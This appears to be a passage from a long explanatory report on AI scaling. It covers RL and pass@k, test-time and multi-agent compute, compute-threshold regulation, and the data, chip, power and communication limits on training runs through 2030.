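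A model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its hundredth. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models beat their base models when k was small but did worse when k was large. They concluded that RL made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and that the base model limited which problems the trained model could solve.

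For example, suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%. If RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

However, results at large values of k can be misleading. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 tries. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues showing that the comparison can change if researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

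Other studies found that RL did extend what a model could solve. In ProRL, a 2025 project that Khatri and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. Cheng and colleagues found that RL usually raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024, especially in maths. But on a task called BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, RL raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

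RL also changed the strategies in the answers. Over 16 attempts per question, the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, the base model compared pairs of positions directly in all 16 attempts, while the RL-trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16. This doesn't prove that RL added a new ability, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts in 44% of cases.

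Researchers can study the effects of RL more closely in chess because they can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. These results help explain why pass@16 barely improved in their larger models even as pass@1 rose. However, 5% is a generous cutoff for an unlikely move, since a move just below it would appear in more than half of all sets of 16 attempts.

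Part of the dispute is about what counts as a "new" ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so strictly speaking, RL can only change those probabilities. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that shifting probability among existing strategies is enough to raise or lower pass@k. If a solution comes up once in 10,000 attempts, a user who makes 1,024 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If RL raises the frequency to once in 100, the user is almost certain to see it, and for practical purposes the model has gained an ability.

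Small changes in the odds can also combine. Shen and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues arguing that RL composes existing skills into new ones. If a task needs two independent skills and the model gets each right once in a thousand tries, it will succeed at the task about once in a million attempts, too rarely for RL to work. If the developer first trains each skill separately to 50%, the model will succeed at the whole task a quarter of the time, which is often enough for RL to improve it further.

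## How much can a trained model gain from more compute in use?

Training fixes a model's parameters, but whoever runs the model still decides how much compute to use on each task. They can let the model write a longer chain of thought, which became useful once developers trained models with RL, or run it many times on the same problem and pick the best answer. In a verifier-guided search, a program checks partial solutions as the model produces them and continues only from the good ones. Several copies of the model can also work together as agents, exchanging messages and dividing up the work. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop with tools such as a command line.

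### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1%, the chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Sixty-nine attempts give an even chance, and about 300 give a 95% chance.

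On a single problem, pass@k rises fast with more attempts and then levels off, but across a whole benchmark it can rise much more steadily. According to *Test-Time Compute Scaling*, Brown and colleagues reported in 2024 that coverage, another name for pass@k, grew log-linearly as the number of attempts rose by a factor of 10,000.

A benchmark whose problems vary widely in difficulty would produce this pattern. Suppose a quarter of the problems have a p of 10%, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%. Ten attempts at each problem give coverage of 19%, a hundred give 43%, a thousand 68% and ten thousand 91%. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 25 points because the model becomes likely to solve problems in the next group at least once.

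Checking individual steps can save far more compute than checking finished answers. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. On average, one complete attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so the model writes about 10,000 steps to get a correct proof. If a verifier rejects each wrong step immediately, the model needs an average of two tries per step, or about 20 steps in all.

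Few real verifiers are that good. In other work from 2024, Snell and colleagues used a trained model to score the steps and adapted their strategy to the difficulty of the problem. *Test-Time Compute Scaling* reports that a small model using this approach could match or beat one 14 times its size.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is right, but someone still has to identify which one. Without a verifier, a user can take the most common answer, but this works only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one, which it usually doesn't when p is 1%.

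A flawed verifier isn't enough either. If it accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts at this p are wrong, however many attempts the model makes. Zhao and Ren therefore treat coverage separately from the accuracy of the answer the user gets.

It's also a mistake to put a model's average success rate into the formula. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard maths problems. Each run solved six, with four in common, so together they solved eight. If the model had had a one-in-eight chance on every problem, two independent runs would have solved about 11 between them, with at most one or two in common. The errors were correlated, because a model that lacks the idea a problem needs on the first attempt will probably lack it on the second.

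If p, the model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt, is zero, more attempts don't help. A p of 10^−30 is no better in practice, because no compute budget allows enough attempts. A few failures aren't enough to tell such a problem from a difficult one, since a model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt still fails three times in a row on one problem in eight.

Extra reasoning can also make answers worse, according to work by Gema and colleagues (2025) cited in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). This can happen when a model keeps revising its answer. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues saw models reach a good answer and then move away from it. Suppose each revision corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 80% accuracy would then drift down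 towards 67%, where the two effects balance.

### Results at different token budgets

Most of the researchers on that paper work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, many more tokens than evaluators usually allow. When a model's context filled up, the program replaced older material with the model's own summary. Each model could submit up to 999 answers per run. The gains in the table are averages over the six models.

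| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge of many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level maths | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
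| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets there are already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models used about 600 times as many tokens for almost no gain. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems, and the variation between models was almost as large as the average gain.

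McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, so these figures are closer to coverage than to the accuracy a user would get. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A user with a new question can't give this feedback unless they can check the answer themselves.

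Larger token budgets help more on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models with 2.5 million tokens had an 80% chance of completing a cybersecurity task that takes a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing a task that takes about 14 hours. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more.

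This doesn't mean a model becomes seven times as capable by using more compute on the same task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons inference costs can rise. Models may be taking on larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task.

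Much of AISI's result seems to come from larger tasks. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. A budget of 2.5 million tokens therefore stops a model partway through a long job, even if it would have finished with more. In one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

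However, more tokens don't bring every model to the same level. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. METR (2026) finds some reason to believe that, with enough spending, new models reach scores that earlier ones probably couldn't have reached at any price. The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of progress in cybersecurity is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

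### The price of an open problem

Mathematics has some of the clearest cost figures, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The list is fixed because AI companies announce their successes and rarely their failures, so a success rate can't be calculated from announced solutions alone.

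Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a main test in which five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other models settled none. Astra also made further attempts with larger budgets and various set-ups, and across all attempts it settled five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
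| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the main test, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. Nearly all of that money went on failed attempts, since the 14 successful ones cost less than $5,500 in total, even at the top of the ranges in the table. All the solutions to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so Epoch might not have found them however often it repeated the original test.

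Astra's success was also very uneven. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at these five problems and in none of 172 attempts at the others. If all attempts had been equally likely to succeed, at about 7%, Astra would have solved around 13 problems. More attempts at the same budget would therefore probably have added less than the formula predicts from the average success rate.

Some of the unsolved problems were within reach of AI. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved somewhere, many of them in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Lean also makes the problems harder. An earlier AI proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

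Outsiders know much less about how much compute went into the most famous results of autumn 2026. OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow. That comes to about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of work for one agent. Agent-hours can't be converted to FLOP without knowing the model's size and how many tokens each agent processed.

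Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in his November newsletter that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. We can't tell from this result how much the model gained from compute in use, because a proof's length isn't a reliable measure of the compute needed to find it.

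Some results depend less on using a lot of compute than on knowing which problem to try. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open mathematics problems. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, then reproduced at least one of the results in their ordinary chat interfaces. These models had an advantage, though, because their users already knew that AI could solve the problem.

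### Gains beyond the training range

A developer might train a model with RL on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens. In use, the model may stop improving at that length, even if given a million tokens, or it may keep improving past it. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls continued improvement past the training range "compute extrapolation". He thinks early reasoning models such as o1 couldn't do it, and that developers began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

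Tillman sets the limit, N, so that at most 1% of the training compute goes to tasks that use more than N FLOP each. He doesn't use the longest training task as the limit because a model would learn little from a few unusually long tasks. The ceiling of extrapolation is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising.

He also defines a slope, which compares the gains past N with what the earlier trend would predict. If f is a curve fitted to the results below N, the slope s at a larger amount of compute C satisfies

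performance at C = f(N) + s × (f(C) − f(N)).

Suppose the curve reaches 60% at N and predicts 70% at ten times N. A model that scores 65% with that much compute has a slope of 0.5. A slope of 0 would mean that the extra compute did not raise the score.

Outsiders can't calculate either number, because developers don't publish how much compute they spend on each training task. Some indirect evidence supports extrapolation, though. AISI describes a model that used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and made progress that earlier models could not.

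Developers probably don't often train on tasks this long. Khatri and colleagues used 768 attempts in each RL step. At a billion tokens per attempt, one step would take 768 billion tokens, and 37 steps would take as many tokens as Z.ai used to pretrain GLM-5.

That argument isn't conclusive. Token counts for agents often include text the model rereads, so a billion tokens may involve much less new writing. And a program that summarises old material divides a long task into many stretches of ordinary length. The model may then be continuing from a summary, a skill it practised in training, rather than reasoning at a length it has never seen. Tillman's definition would still count the gain as extrapolation if the whole task took more than N.

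Tillman expects gains from extra compute to reach a higher limit where models can easily recognise small signs of progress, as in maths and cybersecurity. AISI similarly thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes.

### Do more agents solve harder problems?

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that running many agents in parallel mostly makes work faster. He thinks the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop, so even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

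Naam's case depends on how steeply returns diminish. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1, 1,024 times as many. Logarithmic returns are weaker still, and he thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse. He admits he has less experimental data than he would like.

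Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support him. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that moving from one agent to ten produced the largest gain. With two hours to work, a hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well on Navier–Stokes as 10,000, but that OpenAI hadn't run the experiment because it would cost so much. He gave multi-agent work less than 10% of the credit for the result and the underlying model most of the rest.

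Toby Ord estimates that the output of a team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, which is similar to economists' estimates for human teams. If this held for the Navier–Stokes run, its 10,000 agents did only as much work as 100 to 630 agents would do if working together caused no losses, and a single agent would have needed between one and six years. On these figures, a large team uses compute very inefficiently but gets an answer much sooner.

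Other evidence, though from only a few cases, suggests that teams of agents can sometimes do more than save time. Understanding AI describes a September paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. The teams also completed one task that a single agent never finished.

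Some of Naam's figures bear only indirectly on this question. He points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. AI experiments need their own compute, which extra agents don't supply, so the gap may reflect a shortage of chips more than how well agents solve problems. A flattening benchmark score can also mislead if the underlying model can't solve most of the remaining problems at all.

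The way agents communicate may also limit a team. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* ("Can there be too many AI agents?") reports on a study by researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard, in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of sixteen agents did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into opposing camps. The game rewards consensus, though, which many useful tasks don't require.

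*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues from research on complex systems and human organisations that deep breakthroughs are likely to come from groups of agents that think differently from each other. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems, as the two GPT-5 Pro runs did, so a mixed team might do better than Naam's evidence suggests. A fair test would give a single agent, a team of copies and a mixed team the same total compute, and let each run until it stopped making progress.

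### Rules based on training compute

Regulators and developers often judge a model's risks by testing it before release, and some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Both approaches work best if training largely determines what a model can do. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that this is becoming less true because of "non-model gains", improvements that don't come from a better base model.

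Inference gains come from spending more compute when a trained model is used. Systems gains come from tools, better prompts and the software around the model. For example, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score by changing the harness. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep also shows such gains. It combines a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and it was the first agent based on a language model to find a previously unknown software vulnerability.

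Asset gains come from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as using a thousand times more pretraining compute would. They accept that these gains are hard to estimate because few people have access to the assets.

A weakness of training compute thresholds is that developers can train a model just below the threshold, and users can make up some of the difference by using more compute on each task. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute.

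Suppose a rule applies to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and a model trained with that much uses 10^17 FLOP on a typical task. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would need about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP for the same result. Training the smaller model takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP less, but its extra compute per task cancels that saving after about 37 million tasks. A company serving the public would soon pass that number, so it has good reason to train the larger model. A criminal group interested in a few thousand difficult tasks would use much less compute overall with the smaller one.

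Compute in use can replace training compute only within limits. MIRI finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget. These larger models also gain more from each token on long and difficult tasks, which are probably the ones that matter most for serious misuse. Training-compute thresholds have therefore become weaker, but they still identify the models that can gain the most from a large inference budget.

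"Non-model gain" is a slightly misleading name because the size of the gain depends on the model. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that complex systems can bring increasing returns with better base models, and they want to add to model-level rules, not replace them. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in where the rules apply, but AISI's results support the main point about testing. A model that seemed limited to two-hour cybersecurity tasks before release could complete much longer ones for a customer with twenty times the token budget.

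Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit. They also propose monitoring models after release and overseeing the cloud services that run them. Cloud oversight could reveal an operation as large as 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, but it would do little about someone who downloads an open model and runs it slowly on a few private machines.

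## How much more compute can models use?

A developer with twice as many chips can train a larger model in the same time only if the work can be divided among them. Some of the work has to happen in order, because each update to the parameters starts from the result of the last one. The rest can run on different chips at the same time, and the design of the network largely determines how much of the work can be done this way.

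### Designs that can take in more compute

Before transformers, the leading neural language models were recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. A recurrent network can't process the thousandth token until it has processed the 999 before it. A transformer in training processes every position in the passage at once, and only its layers have to run in order. A transformer with 120 layers runs 120 stages in sequence whether the passage has a hundred tokens or ten thousand. However, it still has to generate text one token at a time.

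In a late 2021 conversation between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers concerned with AI risk, Ngo pointed out that it was hard to make neural networks use more compute at runtime. Yudkowsky replied that designs which "have a harder time eating more compute" are likely to need better versions for that reason. He thought those better versions would plausibly arrive before anyone could scale up to general intelligence.

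Ngo has turned out to be partly right. Within three years, OpenAI's o1 could use far more compute on a question by writing a long chain of thought, which resolved much of his complaint. But this improvement came mostly from RL, a training method, and language models are still based on transformers. Some developers may also have changed how their networks handle long texts. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises a September 2026 test in which the wait for the first token of an answer grew with the square of the text's length for GPT-5.6 Sol, but nearly in proportion to it for Claude Opus 5, though the cause can't be determined from the delays alone.

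Yudkowsky's argument supports the claim that, while compute is growing fast, a design that can't use more of it will probably lose to one that can. It doesn't show that a design able to use many chips will become more capable by doing so.

### Larger batches

In each training step, chips can process different parts of a batch of tokens at the same time, then pool their results and update the parameters once. A larger batch lets more chips work in parallel. It also gives a better estimate of which direction to move the parameters, because it averages over more text. Once the estimate is good, adding more text to the batch barely improves it.

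A common approximation for the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B),

where B is the batch size, S_min is the number of steps needed with an enormous batch, and B_crit is called the critical batch size. At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. A batch ten times larger cuts this to 1.1 times the minimum. The run then has 45% fewer steps, but it processes 5.5 times as many tokens, so most of the extra compute is wasted.

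### Communication between chips

Chips that share a run also have to exchange data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how far this limits a run of fixed length. They assumed three months. Runs rarely last more than six, because the hardware and methods go out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article on the same work, describes four ways to divide a run:

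- Data parallelism gives each chip a different part of the batch. The chips exchange results once per step.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip different layers. Each chip passes its output to the next.
- Tensor parallelism splits a single layer's multiplications between chips, which have to exchange results after every one or two of them.
- Expert parallelism is for networks that send each token through only some of their parts, called experts. Different chips hold different experts.

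Developers combine these methods. Falcon-180B, for example, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, which makes 4,096 chips.

When work is split across more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece and handles it less efficiently. Multiplying two d × d tables of numbers takes about 2d³ operations, while the chip moves about 3d² numbers to and from its memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter, so with enough chips, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

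Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that three-month training runs would start to lose much of their efficiency above about 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's article puts the figure at 2 × 10^28, which is 40 times its estimate for Grok 4. A developer could exceed this by buying more chips and accepting lower efficiency, but only up to a point, because a message between chips takes a minimum time no matter how much data the connection can carry.

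Suppose a model has N parameters and n layers, and trains on 20N tokens in batches of B tokens. It takes 20N/B steps. Each step needs at least 4n exchanges in order, two per layer on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. If an exchange takes time t and the run lasts time T, then

(20N/B) × 4n × t ≤ T, so N ≤ TB/(80nt).

For a three-month training run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds per exchange, the limit is about 400 trillion parameters, or 2 × 10^31 FLOP. In practice, both the batch and the number of layers grow with the model, and Epoch AI expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

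Both limits depend on how fast batches can grow. The main estimate assumes that the critical batch size grows as the cube root of model size. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest that it instead grows as the 0.47 power of dataset size, so ten times as much data allows a batch about three times as large. With that rule, Epoch AI finds that efficiency starts to fall at around 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. Changing this one assumption moves the limit more than a hundredfold, so neither figure is a firm barrier.

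### Enough text to train on

At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 120N². A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, needs about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP needs ten times as many of each, 20 trillion parameters and 408 trillion tokens.

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, and expected it to grow by half by 2030. Counting only text in existing collections would reduce the figure to 100 trillion, while including private data could raise it to 3,000 trillion. On the central estimate, the web has just enough text for the larger run.

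But developers filter out most web text. FineWeb, a public dataset, contains only about 15% of the text collected for it. If a developer keeps a fifth of 500 trillion tokens, it has 100 trillion, and the largest compute-optimal run falls from 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP to 3 × 10^27. Because model size shrinks along with the data, a fifth of the text supports only a twenty-fifth of the compute. Some developers also train smaller models on more text so that the models are cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, a run with as much compute as Grok 4's would need 91 trillion tokens, nearly all of the 100 trillion left after filtering.

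Images and video could add about as much training data as text provides. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and guesses that each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens. That makes over 400 trillion tokens, but researchers know little about how much training on images and video improves a model's handling of language.

### Using the same text again

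The simplest remedy for a shortage is to go through the text more than once. Each pass is called an epoch. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues adapted the Chinchilla formula to this by replacing the number of tokens with an effective number,

U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes and R* is a fitted constant. The first extra pass is worth nearly as much as new text, and later ones are worth less and less. In this formula, though, an extra pass can never do harm.

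Real models can get worse, because they start to memorise the particular text instead of learning what it has in common with other text. This is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes, and added a penalty for it. The simplest version of their law is

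L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U.

Repeated text lowers the third term as much as new text would, while the last term adds a penalty for overfitting. The penalty rises with the number of extra passes through the text and the number of parameters per unique token. In the fullest version of the formula, which fits better, each extra pass does more harm than the one before.

Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that each law recommended for the same budget. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the results were:

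| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

When text is scarce, extra compute eventually helps more if it goes to a larger model than to another pass over the same text. Developers can also use stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training. Raising it to ten times the usual setting cut the penalty coefficient P by about 70%. Strong weight decay makes a model worse when all the text is new, so it helps only when compute is plentiful relative to data. With 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOP, it lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

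A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP on 100 trillion unique tokens would take about four passes over the data. The model would have 0.2 parameters per unique token, compared with 4.4 for the best model in the table, and by the simplest version of the law, its penalty would be about a fourteenth of that model's. But extra data also helps less at that scale, and the model would be 20,000 times larger than any used to fit the law. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm that their exponents hold at the frontier.

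### Text written by models

A developer can also use an existing model to generate training text for a new one. Epoch AI estimated how much compute this might take if the existing model was trained with a tenth of the new model's compute. If both models split their compute optimally between parameters and data, the existing model has about a third of the new model's N parameters, so generating the new model's D training tokens takes about 0.6ND FLOP. If step-by-step reasoning uses ten times as much compute and raises the quality of the text to the new model's level, generation takes about 6ND FLOP. Training takes the same amount, so synthetic text would double the compute needed for a run.

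The calculation depends on step-by-step reasoning improving the text that much. In 2024, Epoch AI had not seen the technique succeed at scale in frontier pretraining. Synthetic data was already useful in code and mathematics, where a program can reject wrong answers. Without good checks, a model trained on other models' output may stop improving or get worse, a problem researchers call model collapse.

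### Chips, power and money

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest AI data centre in November 2026. It estimates that New Carlisle had about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power available for computing equipment, compared with 946 MW at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and 824 MW at OpenAI's Stargate Abilene. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of these three is uncertain. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

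Ranking the sites by computing capacity also changes the order, because they use different chips. In June, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in July, and found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If training runs at 35% of that speed, a site with this capacity could complete about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, six times the estimate for Grok 4.

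The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, production was limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory, which suppliers had nearly sold out until 2026, and by the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. The processors themselves were less of a problem, since that year's H100s would take only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, which makes them. Output can still jump, as it did when the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

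Users have already felt the shortage. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic told subscribers they would reach usage limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began to close its video service, Sora, as its coding assistant reached four million weekly developers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Greater efficiency has offset some of the shortage, with the capacity to run agents growing 4.6-fold over a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

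Funding has kept pace with the growth in compute so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. In June, five of the largest cloud companies were on course, by the third quarter, to invest more than their operations brought in, which would make them rely more on borrowing, outside investors or savings. Yet Epoch AI's August study of Anthropic suggested that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to using more compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

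### The forecast for 2030

Epoch AI forecast in August 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4. It considered each limit separately:

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| Power, at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
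| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in communication | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. Chip supply now looks better than the forecast required. A training run of that size would take almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, the total would need to be about 100 million. The world had over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That total has to grow only 1.6-fold a year to pass 100 million by the start of 2030.

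Power is a tighter constraint. The forecast put the run's demand at about 6 gigawatts (GW), including cooling and other overheads. The largest site under construction that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2.3 GW for computing equipment in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with overheads. The developer would therefore need a much larger site or several linked ones. Developers have time to build more, since the sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW after construction began.

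Linking distant sites looks feasible. Epoch AI calculated that an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre would add about 110 milliseconds to each update, which still allows some 240 million updates in 300 days. OpenAI uses or plans to use Fairwater Wisconsin, Stargate New Mexico and Stargate Abilene, which together should have at least 4.8 GW for computing equipment by 2028. But OpenAI shares the Wisconsin site with Microsoft and also needs computing power to serve its customers.

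The least certain part of the forecast is how long leading developers can expand their compute faster than the chip supply grows. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they had room to take a larger share. Epoch AI warns that once they hold most of it, their growth will depend on total chip production, which would be hard to speed up because the industry already invests close to $1 trillion a year.

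Training compute has grown fivefold a year and chip output 2.5-fold, so developers have to double their share of the world's compute every year to stay on trend. If they started with a quarter of it, they would have all of it after two years. If the largest run grew fivefold a year for two years from Grok 4's release in July 2025, and 2.5-fold a year after that, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in roughly mid-2030. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year from the start, it would reach that size in roughly early 2032. The earlier date may be optimistic, because Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run a year after its release. However, developers disclose little, and they could also devote more of their own chips to a single run.

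Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that scaling is likely to continue through 2030.

### Which limit comes first?

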